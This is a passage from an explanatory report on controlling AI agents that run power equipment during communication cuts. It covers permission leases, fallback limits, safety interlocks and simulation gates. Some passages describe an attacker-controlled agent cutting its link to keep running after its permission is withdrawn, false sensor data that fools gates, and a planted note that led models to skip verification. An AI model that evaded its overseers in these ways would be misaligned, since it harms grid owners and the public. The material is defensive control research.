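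If the runtime instead allows everything, the agent can keep responding to the grid, and the owner loses no service. But the agent can then charge or discharge the battery at any rate up to its full 10 MW for as long as the cut lasts. An attacker who has taken over the agent can also remove every restriction on it by cutting the link.

The remaining option is to apply a signed copy of the policy stored on site. The owner signs the policy with a secret key, and the runtime checks the signature with a matching public key. The check takes milliseconds and needs no network. It shows who issued the policy and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is the latest version. Last year's policy, which might have allowed 0 to 10 MW, still has a valid signature. The runtime should therefore store the highest version number it has accepted and reject any policy with a lower number.

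A local copy also cannot cover rules that depend on events elsewhere. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper with no experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that a policy may need to consider which agent is asking, what it has already done, what it proposes to do next and the state of the whole organisation. The runtime at the battery has all of this information except the state of the organisation.

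Suppose the owner has ten batteries and wants them to be no more than 20 MW off schedule in total. No battery can apply that rule alone during a cut, so the owner has to give each one a fixed share, such as 2 MW either side of schedule, which gives the envelope of 4 to 8 MW. This wastes some capacity, because a battery cannot use a share that its neighbours don't need.

### Why no rule on the site can avoid the choice

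All three rules have a cost, and a cleverer rule would have one too. The argument runs as follows:

1. During a cut, no message from head office reaches the site.
2. The runtime therefore has the same information whether or not head office has withdrawn the permission, so it must do the same thing in both cases.
3. If it lets the agent continue, the agent may act on a permission that no longer exists.
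4. If it stops the agent, it may end a useful service that nobody wanted to end.

So no rule on the site can guarantee both that the service continues and that the agent never acts on a withdrawn permission.

Engineers can soften this conclusion by giving the site another source of information, such as the grid's own frequency or a phone call to someone on site. They can also make stopping the agent less harmful. If the local controller still responds to frequency after the agent stops, the owner might lose only some trading income. But on an island where the agent does work that nothing else can do, stopping it could cause a blackout.

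Computer scientists know a close relative of this argument as the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer proposed it as a conjecture in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a precise version. Their theorem concerns a single item of data that computers on a network can read and write, and it gives each word a narrow meaning:

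- **Consistency** means that the item behaves as if it were on one computer that handles one request at a time. If a write has finished before a read begins, the read must return the new value or a later one.
- **Availability** means that every request to a working computer eventually gets a response. The definition sets no time limit.
- **Partition tolerance** means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

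No system can provide all three. To prove it, Gilbert and Lynch split the computers into two groups and suppose that every message between them is lost. Availability requires that a write in one group finish, and that a later read of the item in the other group get a response. The second group has received no sign of the write, so it returns the old value, which breaks consistency. On the battery, the item is the agent's permission. Head office changes it to "withdrawn" at 6:10, but at 6:15 the runtime can still only read "allowed".

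Gilbert and Lynch first prove this for computers without clocks, and then show that clocks limit the problem but do not remove it. A computer without a clock cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. A computer with a clock can wait for the longest time a reply could take and then conclude that a message was lost. It can therefore return correct data whenever the network works and old data only during a cut.

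In the theorem, availability means that software responds, not that customers have electricity. The theorem doesn't predict a conflict every time the link is cut, because the old permission is still correct if nobody changes it while the link is down. It also doesn't quantify how long a wrong value lasts or how much harm it does, which are the two things an owner can limit.

An owner can't choose to have no cuts, because cables break, so the choice is what to do when one happens. For this reason, course notes from the University of Washington warn against the popular summary "pick any two". Gilbert and Lynch describe the extremes. A system that ignores every request never returns a wrong value, and one that always returns the starting value always responds. For the battery, these extremes correspond to refusing everything and allowing everything.

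They also define a weaker guarantee that allows old data during a cut but requires the system to correct that data once messages have been getting through for a set time. The battery's owner could similarly require any withdrawal of permission to take effect within one minute of the link's return.

### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes a way for workstations to keep their own copies of shared files. A local copy makes a workstation faster, but it goes out of date when someone changes the original. Under a lease, the server does not change the file for a fixed time, such as 10 seconds, unless the workstation approves. Until the lease expires, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. If someone wants to change the file and the workstation does not respond, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

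The server can be sure that the workstation has stopped using the old copy even without hearing from it. Leases added little overhead in the system studied. For a file that only one workstation used, a 10-second lease cut checking traffic to 10% of the level needed to check on every use. All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2012) notes that many modern systems use the technique.

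At the battery, head office could give the agent a two-hour lease and keep renewing it. If the link fails at 6 p.m., just after a renewal, the agent can keep adjusting the output between 4 and 8 MW until 8 p.m. The runtime then ends the agent's control, and the local controller moves to its fallback setting. If head office withdraws the permission at 6:10, it can't stop the agent sooner, but it knows when the agent will stop and can tell the grid operator without hearing from the site.

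A two-hour lease is still subject to the CAP theorem. The owner accepts up to two hours of control it may not want, and loses the agent's service if the disconnection lasts longer. File servers could wait for a lease to expire because a change that arrives 10 seconds late rarely matters. But a battery keeps charging or discharging while head office waits, so the owner has to choose the lease length and the width of the operating envelope together.

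### How long a lease should last

Suppose cuts last 30 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, a common model in which short cuts are frequent and long ones rare. If the whole lease remains when the link fails, the chance that the cut outlasts it is

e^(−lease ÷ average cut)

This is e^(−1), or 37%, for a 30-minute lease and e^(−4), or 1.8%, for a two-hour lease. The agent can be at most 2 MW off schedule, so over two hours the battery can deliver at most 2 × 2 = 4 MWh too much or too little.

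| Lease | Cuts in which it lapses | Average time until a withdrawal takes effect | Largest deviation from schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72% | 9 minutes | 0.3 MWh |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 19 minutes | 1 MWh |
| 1 hour | 14% | 26 minutes | 2 MWh |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 29 minutes | 4 MWh |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 30 minutes | 8 MWh |

The third column assumes that head office withdraws the permission just as the link fails, and that the withdrawal takes effect when the link returns or the lease ends, whichever comes first. By this measure, long leases appear to have little downside. Extending the lease from 30 minutes to two hours adds only about ten minutes to the average delay, because most cuts end long before two hours are up. With one cut a month, a 30-minute lease would interrupt the agent four or five times a year, and a two-hour lease about once every four and a half years.

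The result depends heavily on how often head office renews the lease. If it renews a two-hour lease every ten minutes, at least 110 minutes remain whenever the link fails, and the lease lapses in at most 2.6% of cuts. If it waits until the lease has almost run out, the time left could be anything from zero to two hours, and the lease lapses in about 25% of cuts. Frequent renewal takes only a few small messages, so there is little reason not to do it.

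A few real cuts also last for days or weeks, which is almost impossible under the exponential model. Restoring the satellite links to most of Enercon's turbines took nearly eight weeks. If one cut in twenty lasts for days, a two-hour lease lapses in about 6.7% of cuts instead of 1.8%, and a four-hour lease still lapses in 5%. Extending the lease does little to help in these long cuts, so the owner needs a fallback that works for days.

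The 4 MWh limit also protects less than it appears to, because it measures deviation from a schedule the owner wrote before the cut. If a line has since failed and the grid operator now wants no power from the battery, an agent discharging it at 8 MW would deliver 16 MWh too much in two hours while staying within its envelope.

### Clock errors and deliberate cuts

A lease depends on two clocks, one at each end. Gray and Cheriton calculate the time that the holder can safely use as

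usable time = lease − delivery time − allowance for clock error

or zero if the result is negative. If delivery takes half a second and engineers allow 5 seconds for the clocks, a two-hour lease leaves 7,194.5 of its 7,200 seconds. The same deductions would take more than half of a 10-second lease.

It is dangerous for the battery's clock to run slow or head office's to run fast, because head office may then believe that the lease has ended while the agent is still using it. The opposite errors end the agent's control a little early, which is merely inconvenient. Ordinary drift hardly matters, since a clock that loses two seconds a day loses less than a fifth of a second in two hours.

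A wrongly set clock is much worse. Setting the battery's clock back by an hour turns a two-hour lease into a three-hour one and raises the largest deviation from 4 to 6 MWh. Engineers can avoid this by sending the lease as a duration and measuring it with a timer that nobody can set back. The timer should start when the battery asks for the renewal, because if it started when the reply arrived, a ten-minute delay in the reply would extend the lease by ten minutes. After a restart, the runtime should treat the lease as expired unless it has a reliable record of the time left.

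An attacker can also choose how long a cut lasts, so the averages in the table don't apply. An attacker who controls the agent and wants to keep it running after head office notices can cut the link, and the agent will run until its lease expires, up to two hours later. A 30-minute lease would reduce that maximum to 30 minutes. If the attacker instead wants the battery to lose its agent, they only need to keep the link cut for two hours and a minute, and a longer lease would only delay the loss.

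The owner can't choose a lease length that defeats both a hostile agent and an attacker who gains when the lease ends. The envelope limits what the agent can do before the lease ends, and the fallback setting limits what the attacker gains when it ends. If the battery is nearly as useful under its local controller as under the agent, the owner can choose a short lease and lose little.

### Default limits on Australian rooftops

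Australian electricity companies already use a similar arrangement for rooftop solar, without AI. On a mild, sunny day, the solar panels in one suburb can send more power into the local grid than its cables and transformers can take. To prevent this, companies used to give each home a fixed limit on the power it could export. Many now send limits that change with conditions, called dynamic operating envelopes or flexible exports.

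The messages follow IEEE 2030.5, an international standard for communication between an electricity company's server and equipment such as solar inverters. DEIP's *CSIP-AUS Test Procedures* (2023) describes the Australian version, CSIP-AUS, which adds rules for these changing limits. The server sends controls that each apply for a set period, and the device stores a default control. A test procedure from SA Power Networks, which runs South Australia's local grid, checks that an inverter falls back to this default when no other control is active.

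SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) reports a field trial that began in September 2021. Customers in congested areas could choose a fixed export limit of 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per phase or a flexible limit between 1.5 and 10 kW. Most homes have one phase and some have three. The company's software recalculated the flexible limits every 15 minutes. If an inverter lost contact, its limit fell to 1.5 kW.

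The company chose 1.5 kW because its modelling showed that the existing network could take about that much from each customer in the long run under fixed limits. A home that was exporting 6 kW when its internet failed would lose 4.5 kWh of exports for every hour offline but could still use its own solar power. The low limit also gives customers a reason to keep their connection working.

On average, the limits were at 10 kW, or the full capacity of the customer's system, 99.4% of the time. Inverters kept within them in more than 99.97% of five-minute intervals. The inverters could communicate for only 89.3% of daylight hours, partly because some had too little sun to switch on early and late in the day. The 99.97% figure comes from the devices' own monitoring data, so it is probably better evidence about inverters in contact than about those that had lost it.

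AusNet, the company's partner in the state of Victoria, chose what amounts to a much longer lease. Each night its system prepared 24 hourly limits for the next day, so an inverter that stored them could follow the plan through several hours without communication. But the limits could not reflect anything that happened during the day. The share of intervals over the limit was 1.4%, or 0.04% excluding one faulty installation.

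The two companies also warn that phone and internet services may still be down when the power returns after a long blackout. Inverters would then restart with only their default limits while the grid is weak. Owners setting these defaults therefore have to consider restarts as well as ordinary lost connections.

The practice has spread since the trial. Ausgrid's *Utility interconnection handbook* (2025), written with three other network companies in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, requires devices to return to fallback behaviour, such as default export limits, if they lose contact for any reason. In 2025 Australia also adopted a set of tests that includes one for loss of communication between device and server, according to the Australian National University (ANU, 2025).

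Ausgrid and its partners also reserve the right to revoke a device's certificate without notice during a cyber incident. Combined with the default limit, this should let them revoke permissions without having to reach the device. Once the server stops accepting the certificate, the device can't get new limits and should drop to its default by itself. The battery's owner could do the same by refusing to renew the lease.

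The method also has limits. The same messages can carry an emergency order to cut solar output when the grid is at risk of a blackout. In South Australia, an inverter that had lost contact would miss an order to stop exporting and could continue at 1.5 kW, though that is far better than 10 kW.

These results are the strongest evidence in this area because they come from physical equipment in ordinary homes. But they concern a simple cap on solar exports, and a battery can fail in more ways because it can also charge and run empty. The cap should still work well under AI control, because an inverter can enforce it the same way whether fixed logic or an AI agent chose the output.

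### Software tests of agents' permissions

Research on permissions for AI agents grew quickly in 2026, mostly for business software. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that updates sales records and makes 100 requests per time step. Parakhin withdrew the agent's permission at the start of the simulation and counted the requests it made afterwards.

| How the permission ends | Requests made after withdrawal |
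|---|---|
| It expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| The agent checks it every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| The centre sends a withdrawal, which takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| It covers only 50 requests | 50 |

The figures follow almost directly from the settings, since 100 requests per step for 60 steps is 6,000. But they show why a limit on the number of actions suits a fast agent, because it stops the agent after 50 requests however quickly it works. The advantage disappeared in a simulated bank with slower agents, where the count limit allowed an average of 32 unauthorised requests and the time limit allowed 30.

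The ranking changes again during a cut. A withdrawal from the centre can't arrive until the link returns, so its figure would keep growing until then. Time limits and count limits both keep working (Parakhin notes this for count limits). If the centre waits for every agent to confirm a withdrawal, one offline agent can hold up the whole process.

A count limit would not be enough for the battery. An agent that changes the output every five minutes makes 24 changes in two hours. With a limit of 24 changes and no time limit, the agent could set the output to 8 MW and then send nothing, leaving 23 changes unused while the battery discharged until it was empty. It could also make all 24 changes in a minute. The owner needs the permission to end after two hours or 24 changes, whichever comes first, with a minimum gap between changes. Parakhin also points out that a count limit caps the number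 of actions, not the damage, since a hostile agent allowed 50 actions could choose the 50 most harmful.

The battery that keeps discharging is an effect that outlasts its permission. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes between preventing new uses of a permission and preventing further effects from uses already begun. In one test of Kafka, software that passes streams of messages between programs, the researcher paused a request after a server had approved it. The administrator then deleted the permission, and every server applied the change, but the paused request still went through.

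Santos-Grueiro added a gate that blocks new requests and reports the permission as ended only after earlier requests have finished. In the test system, this closed the gap without blocking unrelated work. Waiting works poorly for the battery, where an earlier instruction might take hours to finish. If the agent loads a four-hour schedule into the local controller at 7:55 p.m. and its lease ends at 8, the schedule could run until 11:55. The runtime should give every instruction an end time no later than the end of the lease, and the local controller should switch to its fallback setting when the lease ends, even if an instruction is still running.

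An approval can also become wrong before anyone acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. The agent approves one for $4,800, and before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's software records the facts behind each approval and rechecks the approval if one of them changes. In a scripted run of 42 cases, it found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, stopped 14 of the actions in time and reversed the other. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the test shows how the method works more than how much it improves on good existing software.

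Shajari's method numbers each version of an agent's authority. An instruction approved under version 41 fails at the last check if version 42 has replaced version 41. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading.

Both methods work only if news of the change reaches the site. If the link were cut, the battery's runtime would still have version 41 and would accept the instruction. However, it can recheck anything it can measure on site. The owner could approve discharge at up to 8 MW only while the battery holds at least 12 MWh and the local voltage is normal. If either condition fails, the approval ends at once, without a message from head office.

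None of these 2026 experiments measured an agent's permissions on power equipment while it was cut off from central oversight. Malik and colleagues came closest by studying agents in daily use on a real network, but those agents couldn't change the devices. A trial at a real battery would be fairly simple to arrange. Engineers could withdraw the permission, block the link, and measure how long the agent keeps control and what the battery does when the lease ends.

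### How much authority to keep on site

The first argument for keeping authority on site is speed, because a small island that loses a power source cannot wait for a distant server. A site that depends on central approval also loses the use of its agent whenever the link fails, and the Australian trial suggests that ordinary internet connections fail fairly often. A central permission server also adds another component that can break or be attacked, and a fault in it could affect every site the company owns.

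The usual objection to local copies of a policy is that they go out of date. An outdated copy can rule out every safe setting. Suppose a line near the battery fails at 7 p.m., so that the grid there can take only 3 MW. If the local policy allows 4 to 8 MW, every output it permits is now too high, and the agent is not allowed to choose a lower one. An envelope should therefore always let the agent move to the fallback setting, even when that lies outside the normal range.

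The parts of a policy also go out of date at different speeds. The battery transformer's rating may stay the same for years, while the evening's schedule is good for a few hours. If someone finds a fault in the agent, confidence in it can disappear in a minute. It makes sense to store the equipment limits permanently at the site and to give the agent only short, renewable permission to depart from the schedule.

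The owner can also narrow that freedom in stages. The agent might be allowed to deviate from schedule by up to 2 MW in either direction for the first two hours of a cut, and by up to 0.5 MW for the next 22. The total deviation over the first day would then be at most 4 + 11 = 15 MWh, compared with 48 MWh if the 2 MW limit lasted all day. After the first day, the local controller would run the battery alone. A cautious owner could skip the middle stage, particularly if the agent earns little in it.

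A lease covering three months of planned isolation would leave the agent almost without supervision. Instead, an authorised person on site could check the battery's records each morning and sign a lease for the next 24 hours. The same person could end the agent's control with a switch that physically disconnects it from the local controller. Both methods work without a network, but only where the owner can get someone to the site every day.

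If that person has a signing key, an intruder could steal it and sign their own policy. The runtime can limit the damage by giving the local key less authority than head office's. For example, it might reject any locally signed lease that lasts more than 24 hours or allows a deviation of more than half a megawatt from schedule, even if the signature is valid.

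## Independent checks on what an AI may do to the physical system

A valid lease and a signed policy show that an agent may give a command, but the command's effect depends on the state of the physical system. Suppose two lines connect a power station to the grid, each able to carry 100 MW, and an agent has permission to switch off either one for maintenance. When the station produces 80 MW, switching off one line is safe because the other can carry the full output. When it produces 150 MW, the same command overloads the other line. A relay soon disconnects that line too, and the grid loses the whole station.

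An independent gate is a check outside the AI that blocks actions whose predicted physical effect breaks a limit. Older safety devices instead measure the plant and stop it when it gets close to danger. Both need correct information about the plant, and a check that uses the same source of information as the AI can repeat the AI's mistakes.

### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock prevents an action under certain conditions. A float switch, for example, can cut the power to a filling pump when the liquid reaches a set height, whatever the pump's controller commands. If engineers wire the switch directly into the pump's circuit, it works without software or a network.

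Process plants use a more elaborate version called a safety instrumented system. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the current edition of the international standard IEC 61511, defines this system to include every device that a safety function needs, from the sensor to the valve that closes. A small computer between them, the logic solver, determines when to act. A separate system runs the plant from day to day, and an AI controller would normally be part of that system.

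The standard grades safety functions by how much they reduce risk. In the first edition (IEC, 2003), a level 1 function makes an accident 10 to 100 times less frequent, and each higher level, up to 4, multiplies that range by ten. If a day-to-day control system doesn't meet the standard, engineers may claim only that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10, and they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

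Suppose an AI controller pushes a reactor towards dangerous pressure once every five years, and a level 2 safety function works 199 times out of 200. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If the AI makes the same mistake every month, an accident happens about every 17 years. The owner therefore needs to know roughly how often the AI's mistakes will require the safety system to act, but doesn't need to prove the AI safe.

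This arithmetic holds only if the two systems fail independently. If they share a level sensor and it sticks, the AI overfills the tank and the safety system doesn't detect it. IEC allows such sharing only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Unless the safety system is designed otherwise, IEC also requires it to keep the plant in a safe state until someone resets the system, so an AI can't restart the plant on its own.

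*Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, adds practical reasons to separate control systems from safety systems. Plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems, and separation lets them do so without rechecking the safety system each time. This benefit will probably matter more with AI models that vendors retrain. The group reports that plants increasingly put both systems on one network, sometimes with a shared engineering computer, and that this increases the security risk. An AI agent or intruder with access to that computer might also be able to alter the safety system.

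At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a petrol tank had an independent safety device that did not work. The *Buncefield* report from the Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major industrial hazards, describes how the tank's gauge stuck at 03:05 on 11 December 2005 while a pipeline was filling it. Three alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers thought the padlock only prevented tampering and left it off. The tank began to overflow at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded just after 06:00, injuring over 40 people.

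If a tank's gauge and a separate switch each fail in one filling out of 100, both fail together in one filling out of 10,000. At Buncefield, a routine test of the switch had left it disabled, so the tank's safety depended on the gauge alone. An owner who relies on a safety system to protect an isolated site should check that the system still works after each test.

Standards bodies are beginning to add AI to this framework. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements for both. IEC 61508, the parent standard for safety systems, is also being revised. Voting on its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable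 electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November. BSI, the British standards body, describes a draft that covers one class of AI software on its own and a second class only in combination with TS 22440. A conventional safety function around the AI is much easier to justify than one that contains AI, because engineers already know how to test it.

A safety instrumented system usually acts only when a measurement reaches a fixed limit, and then typically by shutting something down. A shutdown is suitable for the feed to a chemical reactor, but not for the generators a hospital is running on.

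### A trusted controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the plant. This controller may be an AI that nobody can fully verify. A simpler backup controller is always ready, and a decision module switches to it before the advanced controller can do harm, so the plant keeps running.

The difficulty is choosing when to switch to the backup. Suppose a tank fills at 2 cubic metres a minute and its valve takes 30 seconds to shut, so up to 1 cubic metre enters while it closes. If the module checks once a minute, another 2 cubic metres can enter before the next check. The backup therefore has to take over if a check finds less than 3 cubic metres of room. The module has to keep the plant in what engineers call recoverable states, from which the backup can take over and keep the plant safe from then on.

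Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, calculated this switching point for a small simulated grid. Their method uses a barrier certificate, a formula *h* that gives a number for each state of the grid. The number is negative in every unsafe state, and the researchers prove that the backup controller never lets it fall from positive to negative. At each step the module predicts *h* one step ahead, assuming the AI's proposed action, and switches to the backup if

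predicted *h* − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

It also switches if the grid could move outside the conditions the calculation covers. To avoid switching back and forth, it returns control to the AI only when the grid looks likely to stay safe for several steps.

The AI was a neural network that controlled the voltage of a solar installation, and the backup was a conventional droop controller. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. In one test, a controller that kept raising the voltage took the AI's place. Over 100 runs, the module switched to the backup after an average of 127.4 steps, and the voltage would have broken the limit after 130.2. Each step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the switch came about 9 milliseconds before the limit. That is enough time for electronics to act, and switching so late shows that the module interfered very little. On an island with solar panels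 and a diesel generator, the neural network also settled the voltage faster than the backup, in an average of 77 milliseconds compared with 109.

The approach needs a good mathematical model of the plant. The barrier formula for a grid with only three power sources had 92 terms. Engineers also disagree about how much of the system they must prove safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires proof that the backup, the monitor and the switching rule are safe. Another accepts an unproven backup, as long as the computer always has a recently calculated safe course to return to.

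### Shields

A shield checks each of the AI's actions before it takes effect, but leaves the AI in control. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the original form of shield as a small logical machine that software builds from a formal rule about the order of events. For example, a rule might allow a pump to start only after its inlet valve has been open for ten seconds. If the AI tries to start the pump after four seconds, the shield blocks that command, and the AI can carry on with everything else.

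A shield suits a learned controller that makes occasional bad choices, since the owner can keep using the AI after an action is blocked. But a long series of individually allowed actions can still lead to a dangerous state if the rule doesn't cover it. Later versions simulate the plant a short time ahead or keep a backup controller, which makes them more like Simplex. Xia points out that Simplex and shields both assume the monitor can see the true state of the plant. If the valve's sensor reads "open" when the valve is shut, the shield lets the pump start.

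### Simulating an action before release

A language-model agent on a power grid can propose many kinds of action, and their effects may appear on a line a hundred kilometres away. A gate can check each action by first trying it on a computer model of the grid, as *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes.

The agent can propose one of four things: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some demand or do nothing. The gate applies the proposal to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting power flows. With *x* as the current state, *a* as the action and *f* as the model that predicts the next state, the release rule is

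G(x, a) = [a is well formed] × [f(x, a) is in S]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. S is the set of states that meet every limit the engineers have written down. In those states the grid is in one piece, no line carries more than its rating, every generator is within its range, and the number of customers without power, including critical ones, is within an agreed limit. The gate releases the action only if G equals 1. Otherwise it blocks the action and sends a list of the broken limits to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

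Rafy proves that no released action takes the grid outside S, given three assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment goes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The model exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

If the gate releases an action, G equals 1, so the predicted state is in S. By the third assumption, the real state matches the prediction, so it is in S too. The other two assumptions rule out any way to bypass the gate.

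An owner can meet the first two assumptions with careful wiring and access control, but cannot fully meet the third because no model predicts a grid exactly. The proof also covers only the limits that someone thought to include.

Rafy tested the gate in 1,000 trials on a standard model grid with 14 junctions and 20 lines. A random generator proposed the actions, not a language model, so the results don't show how easily an attacker can mislead an agent. In the 500 trials that represented an attack, the generator had an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe action and did so 421 times. A check on the format of commands stopped none of these actions, a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through, and the gate let none through. The gate usually took about 0.2 milliseconds.

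The zero is limited evidence of safety, as Rafy acknowledges, because he used the same model to define unsafe actions and to choose which actions the gate released. The test mostly shows that the software follows its own rule, so Rafy ran another in which the real grid differed from the model.

| Size of error | Unsafe actions accepted, wrong demand readings | Unsafe actions accepted, true line ratings below the model's |
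|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand did less harm because some readings were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The line ratings with errors were all too high. If the model lists a line's capacity as 100 MW but the line can carry only 80, the gate accepts every action that puts between 80 and 100 MW on it. Engineers could lower all the ratings in the model by 20%, but the gate would then also reject some safe actions.

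### When the grid is already outside its limits

TwinGridShield's rule allows an action only if it leads to a state that meets every limit. A storm that cuts a site's communication links may also leave several power lines overloaded, and the grid may need three or four actions to recover. The rule would block the first of these actions because some lines would still be overloaded afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues compared rules for deciding which actions to accept during a recovery. They had a language model, Qwen3-14B, control a small simulated grid that started with overloaded lines. The model had up to eight steps, with three proposals at each. They ran the simulation 21 times on three difficult starting points, and later 120 times on 24 such points.

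| The gate accepts an action if | Recovered, of 21 | Recovered, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| It removes every overload | 0 | 0 |
| It raises the total overload by no more than 5% | 9 | 96 |
| It overloads no new line | 20 | 113 |
| It overloads no new line and makes no existing overload more than about 5% worse | 21 | 120 |

Without a gate, the model recovered in only one of the 21 runs. A good gate helped it succeed by refusing bad actions before they changed the grid, so the model had to try something else from the same position.

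Limiting total overload works badly because an action can shift danger from one line to another. If two lines are overloaded by 10 units each and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line's overload nearly doubles. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can avoid this problem entirely, because any score must rank some pairs of states in which one line is less overloaded and another more.

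The rule against new overloads recovered the grid almost as often as the strictest rule, but it was much less safe. The researchers listed 42,410 unsafe actions on grids with both voltage and overload problems. The rule against new overloads accepted 63.2% of them, while the strictest rule accepted none. The list came from a systematic search, so these figures don't show how often an agent would propose such actions.

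Even the strictest rule lets an overload grow slightly at each step. If the gate accepts eight steps that each increase the overload by 5%, it ends up 48% worse. The guarantee also depends on the real grid responding exactly as the simulation does.

### When the agent and the gate share false information

An attacker can falsify the information a gate relies on. Messages that mislead an agent, as they did in NRT-Bench, don't affect a power-flow calculation, but false measurements do. Xia studied this on a simulated local grid with 123 junctions and 26 solar installations. The operator had limited solar output to keep voltages down, and groups of owners asked to export more. A request was unsafe if it would raise the voltage at any point more than 5% above normal. Xia tested 1,654 requests, all close to that limit.

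A local grid has too few sensors to measure every point, so the operator's software estimates the voltage everywhere from readings, forecasts and records. It also flags readings that disagree with the rest. Solar installations often send their readings through their makers' cloud services, and few other sensors cover the same spots. An attacker who controls those readings can therefore shift the estimate without creating much disagreement for the software to flag.

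A conventional gate that used this estimate approved only 3% of unsafe requests when the data was accurate, but 95% when the data was false. It approved so many with false data because it was using the same wrong voltages as the agent.

Xia's alternative takes readings from four customers' electricity meters, which reach the operator by a separate route. It adds the model's predicted voltage rise for the requested action to each reading. Suppose the estimated voltage is 3.0% above normal and the request would add 1.2%. The conventional gate calculates 4.2% and approves the request, but if a meter shows 4.4%, the new gate calculates 5.6% and refuses it. The new gate can also apply a quarter or half of the request first and check that the voltage responds as predicted.

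| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false data | Safe requests rejected, honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional, 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional, 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Conventional, asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares the four meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adds the predicted rise to the four meters' readings, then tries part of the request | 3.1% | 22% |

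A bigger safety margin is a poor defence, since an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. Asking the same source again is nearly useless because the attacker sends the same false answer. Xia's gate rejected 22% of safe requests, which is a real drawback, but all of those requests were within 1% of the limit, and the gate would seldom reject one further from it.

Xia found that the gate approved fewer unsafe requests when it checked the same four meter readings directly than when it fed them into the operator's estimate. Many false readings in the estimate outweighed those four, which moved it only about a sixth of the way back to the truth. With both methods tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests using the estimate and 8% using the direct check.

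Xia then let the attacker design attacks for each gate. One attack exploited a weakness in how the new gate predicted the voltage rise and got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia removed the weakness by making the gate calculate from the operator's own commands instead of from reported output. After that change, the best attack on the new gate got 20% through, compared with 78% when the meters only fed the estimate. The new gate let through 1.7% of requests that would exceed the limit by more than half a percentage point. The attacker could search only a fixed set of attacks, so a more capable attacker might do better.

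Ordinary mistakes in the records were harder to deal with. A local grid usually has three live wires, called phases, and a record may list a solar installation on the wrong one. When this happened, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's gate approved 12%. Although the meters were independent of the solar data, this mistake could still affect them because the same records listed the phase of both the solar installation and each meter. Xia also points to older experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. A gate and an agent from the same vendor may well share errors too.

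### Whether the agent has to use the gate

Claude models checked the evidence fairly well without being forced to. In 1,500 runs, Xia gave Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tools that included the grid estimate, the meters and a small trial step. With no gate, the models read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs. Under the false-data attacks, they faced 174 unsafe requests and caused no violations, while a simple program that trusted the estimate approved all 174 requests.

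A note in the data saying that verification was unnecessary weakened this habit. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. The gate removed seven violations and added none when Xia applied it to the models' decisions in these and other tests.

Xia then offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. In half the runs they could choose whether to use it, and in the other half the grid accepted only the exact settings the gate had approved. Xia ran the same tests on a simple program that never used the gate.

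| Who proposed the action | Used the gate when free to choose | Violations in 164 unsafe requests, free to choose | Violations, gate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| Program that ignores the gate | 0% | 72 | 0 |

The small increases for Haiku and Sonnet could easily be due to chance. Almost all their violations were actions that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of incorrect phase records, so forcing them to use the gate more often could not help. The requirement prevented all 72 violations by the careless program, but it also blocked every safe request, because the program never asked for approval.

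The requirement lowered the share of safe solar output released under the Claude models by two to five percentage points. That loss seems reasonable, because an owner can't be sure that the model on site will be as careful when the site is cut off, particularly if a smaller model has taken over. But Xia tested only single decisions on one simulated grid, with models from one company.

### What each check loses during a cut

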